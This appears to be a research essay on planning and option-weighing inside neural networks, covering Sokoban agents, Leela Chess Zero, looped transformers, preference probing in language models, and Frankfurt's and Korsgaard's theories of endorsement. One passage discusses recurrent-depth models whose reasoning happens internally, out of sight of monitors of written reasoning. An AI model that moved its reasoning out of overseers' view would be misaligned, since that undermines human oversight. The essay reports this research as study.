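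If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, an ordinary program can efficiently solve some planning problems that a circuit of very low depth cannot. A language model can get around this limit by writing, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as the only way a standard transformer can pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones.

### An agent that runs its layers again

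In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level impossible. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train agents on this game. They gave the agents no planning procedure and no model of how the game works, and relied on training to produce any useful planning ability.

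Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has a memory laid out like the board. In the version that later researchers studied, each of three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from that square and its immediate neighbours. The three layers run in order three times before every move. The researchers call each run a tick, and at the end of each tick the third layer's output goes back into the first. The agent therefore applies nine layers in sequence before it moves. Its memory carries over to the next move, whereas Leela starts afresh.

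Researchers can also give the agent extra ticks by showing it the opening position several times without carrying out its moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, though the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. When the agent lacked the extra time it needed to solve a level, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. This suggests that more computation prevents hasty moves, but success rates don't measure what happens to the agent's plan during the thinking steps.

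### Reading the agent's plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for two pieces of information about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Neither is visible in the current position, because both depend on what the agent does later.

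The researchers trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. A probe that read only the agent's 32 numbers for a single square did far better than one that read the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent seems to store its plan for each square in that square's numbers. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though the routes often had flaws such as a missing arrow.

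These routes developed from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the agent could extend several at once. Bush and colleagues also show routes that changed. In one level, the probe first read out an obvious short route for a box, but a wall blocked that route, and the probe later read out a longer one that worked. In another, the agent switched the target for one of its boxes. Their other examples include levels in which walls appear or disappear during play.

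The researchers call these examples suggestive of evaluation, which is about right, since they are individual cases chosen for display. Averaged over 1,000 games, the probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour improved steadily during five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks. But the predictions would improve whether the agent was replacing bad routes or just filling in the missing parts of good ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans also got longer during thinking steps, so at least some of the improvement must come from extending them.

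The interventions test more conclusively whether the agent uses these representations. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's memory at the squares on the short route. They also added the probe's direction for moving along the long route at the start of that route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with adding random directions of similar size.

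| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The researchers kept the short route marked "never" at every step, so the agent may have planned around it as if it were blocked. The result is still informative because they marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. In the examples they published, its whole internal plan changed along with its behaviour.

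Taufeeque and colleagues tested the same kind of representation on difficult standard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing what the probe read at one square changed the box's direction as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when they tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. The agent did not make many of the intended pushes that would have ruined the level.

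They also report that when they forced a worse plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This looks like the clearest case of revision so far, but they give no figure for how often it happened. They had changed the plan only at the square that the box, target or agent currently occupied. The rest of the old plan was still in memory, so the agent could have restored it without working out that the new one was worse.

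### Circling to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 of these loops and found that most began in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a loop, the agent's plan matched its later moves less closely than at comparable moments in other games (an F1 score of 0.51 against 0.68). The plan then improved about 60% faster per step.

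Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the beginning removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers made the agent stand still for as long as a loop would have lasted, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Looping and standing still have little in common except the extra computation they allow, so this is good evidence that most loops serve to gain that computation. Some loops may be accidents, since plans improved no faster during many of them than at other times.

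This behaviour depends on the state of the plan and delays moves the agent can't undo. The agent doesn't need to judge separately that the plan is unfinished. A weak or incomplete route might fail to trigger a push, and the agent would then wander until the route got stronger.

### How routes grow, fail and compete

Bush and colleagues showed that routes changed but could not show how. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism in the network's weights. The agent's three layers have 96 channels in total, each with one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them and identified 59 that represent routes. One channel, for instance, is active wherever the agent is going to push a box to the right.

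When they repeatedly erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased. Setting the box channels directly also redirected the agent 86% of the time, compared with 83% for the earlier probe.

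A route starts when the network detects a box, a target or the agent and activates the route channels beside it. Small filters then extend the route one square at a time. If a box is due to move right, one filter copies the activation to the next square to the right, where the box will arrive. A matching filter extends routes backwards from the target. Other filters let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

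Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the route channels. The filters that extend a route also spread these values along it. If a route that has grown forward from a box runs into a wall, the backward filter carries the negative value from the wall towards the box and erases the route's last few squares. An alternative can then grow in their place. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking. It explains the kind of change that Bush and colleagues saw when a longer route replaced a direct one.

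If two routes remain, they compete at any square where they lead in different directions. Each direction's channel suppresses the others, so a small advantage quickly grows. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box, down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

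Only the channels for moves in the near future compete. A separate set of channels holds later moves, so the network can keep a plan to push a second box right across a square while it is still pushing the first one down across the same square.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent held several plans at once, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search. But the level with two equal routes shows that it can hold at least two plans at once. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to its target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. This process can select a good route even if nothing in the network measures route length, though whether it amounts to weighing the routes remains open.

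This is stronger evidence of revision than a set of examples, because the filters apply the same rule in every level. The researchers found the same kinds of filters and the same competition in four other separately trained networks, though their account is incomplete because they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. The agent abandons a route because the route hits an obstacle or because a rival route suppresses it. More ticks don't always help. On long zigzag levels, an adapted version of the agent failed once the board reached 16 squares a side, however many thinking steps it had. When the researchers in the later study made the extension filters 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a level 40 squares a side, which suggests that long routes had been fading before the agent could complete them.

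### What language models solve without writing

Language models have no comparable loop unless their designers add one, so researchers have measured how much the models can do in a single pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model is given the list of connections and the point at the end of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model must trace the connections. The researchers make the puzzle harder by lengthening the branches, and say a model can solve a given length if it does detectably better than guessing.

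A small eight-layer transformer, trained only on the correct answers, solved branches of up to three steps. Qwen-3 32B and GPT-4o, trained the same way, solved up to five. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but with its written reasoning switched off it solved up to five steps, or seven when the prompt included worked examples. Models trained to write out each step solved branches of 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

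Xu and colleagues' conclusion that current models have to write down complex reasoning goes somewhat beyond their results. They note that small transformers have solved at least 15 steps in one pass after training on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles. Their own models, trained on shorter branches, also managed up to eight steps, a length they could not learn directly. The limit therefore seems to depend as much on what a model can learn from right and wrong answers as on how many steps its layers can carry out.

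The paper uses "backtracking" to mean that a model starts at the target and traces the branch back to the centre, whereas in Sokoban the word means giving up a route after finding that it fails. The models' errors fit the paper's description. When branches were longer than Qwen-2.5 7B could handle, 95% of its wrong answers were points on the right branch but too far from the centre, as if it had stopped tracing too early.

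A possible exception is the puzzle with only two branches. The small transformer spread its attention about evenly between them, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it may have followed one branch and switched to the other if the first did not lead to the target, which would be a simple revision. But its attention was just as evenly spread in the two-branch puzzles it failed to learn, so this pattern is poor evidence that it switched branches.

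Extra tokens can help a model even when they contain no reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when it had to answer maths problems immediately, got 45% right without filler and 51% when the prompt included filler such as a string of numbers before the answer. Like the Sokoban agent's thinking steps, filler allows more computation before the answer. But it does so by adding positions where the model can compute in parallel, and information still passes through the layers only once on its way to the answer. The Sokoban agent's extra ticks lengthen the sequence of computations.

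### Language models that loop

Designers can lengthen the chain in a language model too. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), summarises research in which a model with k layers, looped L times, performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. It also describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that matched one with about 50 billion.

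Another approach carries activations from one token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a continuous latent chain of thought, in which the model's final activation replaces the written token as the next input. The design in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) keeps the written token but combines it with the final activation from the previous pass. This gives the lower layers access to what the upper layers computed, a route that a standard transformer lacks. Models with this design performed as well as ordinary models trained on substantially more data, and often wrote shorter reasoning.

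*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) compares such designs by how long a model can compute without passing through text that began as natural language. This depth has grown slowly in models with public weights and mostly follows their number of layers. A model that feeds its activations back into itself could reach a far greater depth, because it could keep working on them for a whole conversation.

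Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI uses recurrent depth in a leading commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, though the company says it has limited how much it does so. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that Astra could apparently solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head".

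Astra also writes less reasoning than earlier models, which may be because it now does its rethinking internally. It could also be because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written working whether or not it loops. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* attributes this second explanation to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka. We would expect shorter text in either case, so we can't use its length to choose between the two explanations.

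None of this work on language models shows a plan being revised. Looping and feedback allow longer chains of computation, and the gains in accuracy show that models use them, but a model could use every extra round to extend its first plan. To show revision, researchers would need to find a representation of one target being replaced by another in the activations between rounds, then alter that representation partway through to show that the answer depends on the switch. A looped transformer should be convenient for testing this, since the same layers process the activations in every round and a probe trained on one round may work on the next.

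## Whether networks compare options and what settles the choice

A network can hold two options and end up with one of them without weighing them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it wrote its line, and in the Sokoban agent the stronger of two routes suppressed the weaker. Neither finding shows that the network rated the options. Weighing takes three things:

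1. The network represents two or more options at the same time.
2. It gives each of them a value, a quantity that depends on how good the option is by some standard.
3. Its choice depends on how the values compare.

Leela Chess Zero meets all three conditions when it plays with its usual tree search. For each move a in a position s, the search stores the average predicted result Q of the continuations it has tried, the number of visits N, and the probability P that the policy network gave the move. Sandmann and colleagues give the rule for what to explore next, which is the move with the highest value of

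Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where c sets how much weight the second term gets. That term favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The engine finally plays the move with the most visits. But ordinary software does the comparing here, and the values come from separate forward passes on later positions. It is harder to tell whether a network does anything similar within one pass.

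The policy network by itself gives every legal move a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a move A with score a,

p_A = e^a / Σ_m e^m

where the sum runs over the scores of all the legal moves. Each option has a number and the largest number wins, which looks like weighing. But any network that ends in a softmax does this, including a language model that writes "a" before every noun. For the test to mean anything, the scores have to track how good the options are, and the comparison has to involve more than this last step.

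A score can still be a value in another form. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, cite a result about an idealised agent that trades off reward against randomness:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a, Q(s,a) is the value of taking it, V(s) is the value of the situation, and τ sets how random the agent is. For such an agent, the probabilities encode the relative values of all the options. Leela is not ideal in this sense, but it learned to predict how a search divides its visits among moves, and the search mostly visits good ones. Its scores should therefore track move quality fairly well in the kinds of position it trained on.

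### Puzzles with two promising moves

Cruz searched about 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions in which the network divided its probability between two first moves, and found 609. The network gave each of these moves a probability of at least 30%, and after either one it gave the reply and the follow-up at least 70% each. One line was the puzzle's winning line and the other was an alternative. The first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares. Cruz excluded checkmates because the network seems to handle them differently.

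Cruz then patched one square at a time, using an altered position in which both first moves were worse. Patching the landing square of the alternative's first move consistently made the main first move more likely. Patching the landing square of the alternative's third move often did too, and the results were similar with the two lines reversed. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines of play.

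The third-move result is more informative. Neither first move lands on that square, so the network must be using information about how the alternative would continue. This holds for both lines, so the network seems to represent both in one pass, which is the first condition. However, each group that Cruz plots has only 36 to 111 puzzles, and in at least half of the puzzles the two first moves were not very evenly matched.

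The third condition is harder to establish, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose the two moves have 45% each and all the others share 10%. If patching lowers only the alternative's score, by 1, the new probability of the main move is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45e^(−1) + 0.10) ≈ 0.63

The main move rises from 45% to 63% although its own score has not changed. Cruz measures log odds, but this doesn't remove the problem, since

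log odds of A = a − ln Σ_{m≠A} e^m

and the right-hand side goes up whenever a rival's score goes down.

A network that scored each line in isolation would therefore produce the same results. Another of Cruz's experiments suggests that the network does roughly this. In these puzzles, the attention head L12H12 carried information from each line's third-move square to the same line's first-move square, but carried little between the lines. Cruz describes the two lines as "processed independently", though other heads could still connect them.

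Comparing the main move A with a third move C, which belongs to neither line, would help show whether the network's rating of A depends on the alternative. The ratio p_A / p_C equals e^(a−c), which doesn't contain the alternative's score. If damaging the alternative also raised A relative to most other moves, the network would have changed its rating of A because the alternative got worse. Cruz reports log odds only for the two leading moves, so we can't tell from the published results whether this happens.

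In some positions that Cruz composed by hand, with two different checkmates available, L12H12 also linked the third-move square of one mate to the first-move square of the other, which hints at a connection between the lines. Cruz suggests that this reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. But the head may simply respond to any square where mate is possible, and the network sometimes chose neither mate. In another puzzle, one first move allowed two different mates, and both supported that move rather than competing.

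### A winning move found and then dropped

Sandmann and colleagues tracked Leela's choice of move from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which passes the activations after a given layer directly to the output stage, as if the later layers had added nothing. Leela's layers also rescale the activations, so the researchers kept the later rescaling and set the later layers' other contributions to zero. This gave them a full set of move probabilities for every layer.

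In the middle layers, the ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking, so the early layers do not simply hold a weaker version of the final choice. In one puzzle, the leading move was first a queen move, then a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and became the correct knight sacrifice only at the output. The network also gains most of its strength late. In a tournament between layers, the second-to-last layer was rated 1670 and the final output 2268.

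Because the top-ranked move changes this often, one layer can rank the right move first and a later layer can replace it. The researchers call such cases forgotten puzzles, and they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on a set of 8,648. Nearly the same filter yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. For the forgotten puzzles, the researchers also required the network to find the player's later moves once the first had been played, so the follow-up did not cause the difficulty. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

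The evidence of look-ahead makes it unlikely that luck generally explains why one of the 15 layers ranks the right move first. In 85.9% of the puzzles that the researchers could test, patching the third move's landing square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. They also cut the single connection in L12H12 that carries information back from the third move. In puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still led at the second-to-last layer, the right move lost its lead 29.9% of the time after this cut, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections instead. When they cut both the single connection and a similar one in a second head, the right move lost its lead 44.4% of the time.

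The researchers treat these percentages as lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Look-ahead therefore works normally in most forgotten puzzles and clearly produces the right answer in many, though perhaps not all. The network can also count as "finding" the right move when that move is only narrowly ahead of the others. In the puzzles used for the cutting experiment, the right move had a median probability of only 39% at the second-to-last layer.

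### What displaces the winning move

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To check whether this reflects a general taste for safety, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish for concepts such as the safety of one's own king. For each concept c they computed

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) Δc_m

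where Δc_m is the change that move m would make to the concept's score and π_ℓ(m) is the move's probability at layer ℓ. Over 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

The researchers then steered the network against these preferences. The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen this setting using a separate, more varied set of 10,000 puzzles, on which the steered network solved 519 it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

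This is good causal evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the override. But steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had found the right move, so it does more than uncover a solution that was already there. Nearly all the forgotten solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive will often help, whatever caused the original failure. The researchers tested whether their safety concepts were just stand-ins for these types of move. Three of the four concepts steered the network clearly better than would be expected if they were, while the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, did only slightly better.

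Steering at layer 2 gives more specific evidence of an override. The steering left the right move's probability almost unchanged through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening whatever the final layer does against the right move.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP must have changed the choice. That MLP can use information about a rival move only if attention has already brought it to the same square, so it can't compare the moves directly. Instead, it seems to add a bonus to moves that look safe, which is sometimes large enough to lift them above a sacrifice that the network had ranked first. The researchers haven't worked out how the network implements this.

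The final layer still helps on balance. Among the puzzles the network solved, the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer only 76.7% of the time, so the final layer corrected the choice in about 5,500 puzzles. It replaced a correct move with a wrong one in about 3,800. Both figures come from difficult tactical puzzles, where caution does more harm than usual.

The override is a mistake by the standard of the network's own training. The researchers took each forgotten puzzle and ran the search that had generated the network's training data. The resulting training targets gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average, and gave it the most weight in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, training would have pushed the network towards the solution. The override most likely comes from a learned tendency that helps the network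 in other positions.

### One value for the whole position

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head estimates a higher chance of winning for the player after the correct move than after the move the network played. This could suggest that the network plays a move even though it has computed that another is better.

However, Sandmann and colleagues obtained these predictions by making each move on the board and running the network again on the new position. The researchers then compared the predictions from these two extra passes themselves. In the original pass, the value head doesn't predict a win. The table gives its average predictions.

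| | Win, before the move | Draw, before the move | Loss, before the move | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The researchers explain the low figure for forgotten puzzles with an equation from reinforcement learning. The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move:

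V(s) = Σ_m π(m|s) V(s → m)

Computing the right-hand side by running the network on every possible next position gave an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct prediction of 21.6%. More than half of that average came from the correct move, to which the network still gave a 17% probability. The value head therefore predicts the result of the moves the network is likely to play, including its mistakes.

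The value head therefore can't meet the second condition for weighing, because it gives one value for the whole position, like V in the equation, whereas weighing needs a value for each option, like Q in the search rule. Within the original pass, the only known candidates for these separate values are the move scores themselves. Adding search does provide them, and it greatly improves play. The engine played the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it could examine 800.

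### Preferences inferred from a language model's choices

Language models have no value head, so researchers usually start from their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question in both orders, to allow for models that favour the first option. They then fitted a utility to each outcome x, with mean μ_x and variance σ_x², so that

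P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In questions with free-form answers, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

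The formula compares two values, but it is the researchers' summary of the model's choices, not a description of how the model makes them. It would fit a table of memorised answers just as well, if those answers were consistent.

Later studies disagree about how consistent the choices are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices across seven models, but that these preferences did not act as incentives in behavioural experiments. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements systematically and found the models less coherent than earlier work had suggested, with coherence depending more on whether a model reasoned before answering than on its size. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) classed many models' trade-offs as weak or absent, and as unstable.

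By contrast, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had models choose between real-world tasks and again found stronger and more coherent preferences in more capable models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from choices with uncertain outcomes. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. All of this evidence is about behaviour, and even perfectly coherent choices would not show whether the network represents a value for each option.

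Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on the open models to predict an outcome's utility from the activations for its description. In larger models, the probes did nearly as well as the fitted utilities. They call this direct evidence of utility representations, but they did not alter the activations in this experiment, so it shows only that the activations contain the information. A probe could also succeed by detecting ordinary facts about an outcome that correlate with preference, such as whether anyone dies in it.

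### Values found in the activations

Several later studies did change the activations. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, recorded Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations while it supported or opposed 175 statements about values. Shifting the activations along the direction in which they varied most changed the model's choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". But this direction was almost identical to one that separated true statements from false ones, so it may represent agreement as much as goodness.

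The same push also changed the model's written reasoning. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". In that case the internal stance came before the written reasons. But the intervention shifts the model's overall stance, which doesn't show that the model rates two options separately. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) has a similar limitation. Steering changed the model's choices between immediate and long-term rewards, but the paper notes that this does not identify the complete circuit behind the preference.

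Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou report something closer to Leela's value head. In several language models, fewer than 1% of a layer's units were enough to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be right. They call these units value neurons. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the top 1% of them to zero in one early layer at a time cut accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3% on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary, partly because value neurons may overlap with the units that have unusually large activations. Value neurons predict how likely the model is to succeed from its current state, which is again one value for the situation rather than one for each option.

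### Giving each option its own value

The best evidence so far comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026). They gave models two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a harmful request, and let them choose which to complete. They fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did, then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the fitted utilities. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model did worse, which suggests that the Gemma probe was drawing on more than the subject of the task.

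The researchers then changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. The probe normally rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, but this order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. It did not reverse for the probe on the text-embedding model. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose in line with the model's choices. The activations therefore seem to contain information about how favourable a task is to the persona the model has adopted, which is close to meeting the second condition.

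For the third condition, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The model chose the first task about 1% of the time at one extreme and about 99% at the other. Random directions of the same size had no effect. This experiment is more relevant to weighing than the other steering experiments because it alters the two options separately within the same prompt.

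When the researchers steered only one task, the effect was weaker. For pairs of harmless tasks, lowering one task's value could fully control the choice, but raising it helped only a little. The researchers suggest that the model already rates most ordinary tasks highly, so there is little room to raise their values. The model might also be following a simpler rule than comparison, such as avoiding any task whose value is too low. Lowering both values by the same amount would be one way to test this. If the model compares the tasks, it should mostly keep its original choice, but under the simpler rule both tasks could become unacceptable and the choice might become arbitrary.

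In a further experiment, the researchers ran pairs of tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. This reversed the model's choice more than half the time in layers 28 to 34, but had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 onwards. Steering on the tasks' own tokens influenced the choice in layers 17 to 26. Most likely, information on those tokens influences the choice first, and the model then stores the result at the end of the message, where later layers read it.

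The information stored there looks more like a decision than a pair of values. In a smaller set of pairs, copying the activation reversed the choice about 84% of the time. Copying still reversed the choice about 31% of the time when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, so part of the stored information is which position to pick. Gilg and colleagues think the rest identifies the preferred task. That is doubtful for pairs in which the model prefers the same task in both orders, because a signal for that task would leave the choice unchanged. They call this part of their evidence tentative, and they have not traced the step at which the two values would become one choice.

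The model also doesn't seem to need the direction the researchers found. When they removed it from every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering was strongest. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Other directions may carry the same information, or strong steering may work through a mechanism the model rarely uses.

Results from a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, make the second possibility harder to dismiss. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences even better than Gemma's, but steering along it at a similar strength shifted Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering never shifted them by more than 17 points. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen's design may make it harder to steer with a single direction.

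## What reflective endorsement theories ask of an agent

An agent can be good at weighing its options without ever asking whether what it wants is worth wanting. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such an agent in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*). His example is a drug addict who may think carefully about how to get the drug but never considers whether he wants the craving to govern what he does.

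Theories of reflective endorsement try to explain what this addict lacks. In all of them, a person must accept a motive in some way for it to be fully their own, but the theories differ on what accepting it involves. In Frankfurt's version, the person's desires must fit together in a certain way, which can happen without any deliberation. Other versions require the person to examine the motive, to judge what is worth doing, or to keep to a policy over time. An agent could therefore meet the requirements of one theory but not those of another.

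### Wanting a desire to win

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

Frankfurt's theory depends on second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire should lead to action. Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know how the craving feels. The doctor wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and might even make taking it impossible.

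He illustrates this with three addicts whose cravings are all irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the second desire. When the craving moves him to take the drug anyway, he does so against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, even though the craving would have made him take it whatever he thought of it.

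Frankfurt allows that a wanton may "possess and employ rational faculties of a high order". By his definition, all nonhuman animals with desires are wantons, and so are very young children. But he thinks a member of another species could in principle be a person, if its will had the right structure.

Frankfurt's 1971 theory requires an agent that can reflect, but it doesn't require a separate act of deliberation behind each second-order volition. Frankfurt says that people may form such a volition capriciously, on any basis or none, and that it expresses an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference. It need not involve effort either, since some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought. He also allows that desires can be unconscious. He does require a capacity for reason, because only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own will.

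### How much thought an endorsement takes

Frankfurt's later work makes endorsement seem even less like deliberation. *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) describes accepting one's own motives as the default, which people reach so easily that they rarely notice. They may accept a motive gladly or in weary resignation. Their responses to their own motives "need not be especially thoughtful, or even entirely overt", and they can push an unacceptable desire away without being aware of doing so.

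Frankfurt's later view of deliberation is stricter, however. In 1971 he said that some animals appear to deliberate and to make decisions based on prior thought. He later denied that animals can make decisions at all, because making up one's mind is something a mind does to itself. An insect that dodges a swatting hand keeps adjusting its movements to the situation, which Frankfurt counts as intelligent behaviour but not deliberation.

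Frankfurt distinguishes goals from desires. Suppose a father who loves his son has a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill him. Firing a pistol at the son would satisfy the desire, but Frankfurt thinks this gives the father no reason to fire it, not even a weak reason that better ones outweigh. A desire only raises the question of whether to identify with it. Once a person does, its object becomes one of their goals, and they can start to reason about how to reach it. On this account, endorsement makes deliberation possible, so it can't in general result from deliberation.

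In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) starts from a similar picture but gives scrutiny a much larger role. She argues that an animal's attention is fixed on the world, whereas a human being can also attend to their own perceptions and desires. Someone who feels an impulse to act can step back from it, and once it no longer dominates, they must ask, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" For Korsgaard, a reason is whatever survives this kind of reflection. She thinks knowledge of one's own mental states is no more certain than any other knowledge.

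Her test applies to a maxim, which combines an act with its purpose. She adapts an example from Plato with three maxims:

- I will keep my weapon because I want it for myself.
- I will refuse to return your weapon because I want it for myself.
- I will refuse to return your weapon because you have gone mad and may hurt someone.

Only the second maxim is bad. It has the same purpose as the first and the same act as the third, so the fault must lie in how its act and purpose fit together. Following Kant, Korsgaard asks whether the person could will the maxim as a law.

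The laws a person can will depend on what Korsgaard calls their practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself". People have many of these identities, such as being a friend, a member of a religion or a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist tempted to reveal a patient's secrets can refuse on the grounds that psychiatrists don't do that.

It is less clear whether Korsgaard requires an act of scrutiny every time. In her description of Kant's view, the agent tests each impulse as it comes up. But she also says that she uses "reflection" to mean the structure of mind that makes thoughtfulness possible, not thoughtfulness itself. In a footnote she argues that no human can be a true wanton, because someone who acts on every passing desire is treating those desires as reasons and so is committed to a principle, which counts as a second-order volition. Such a person could have a second-order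 volition without ever having scrutinised anything.

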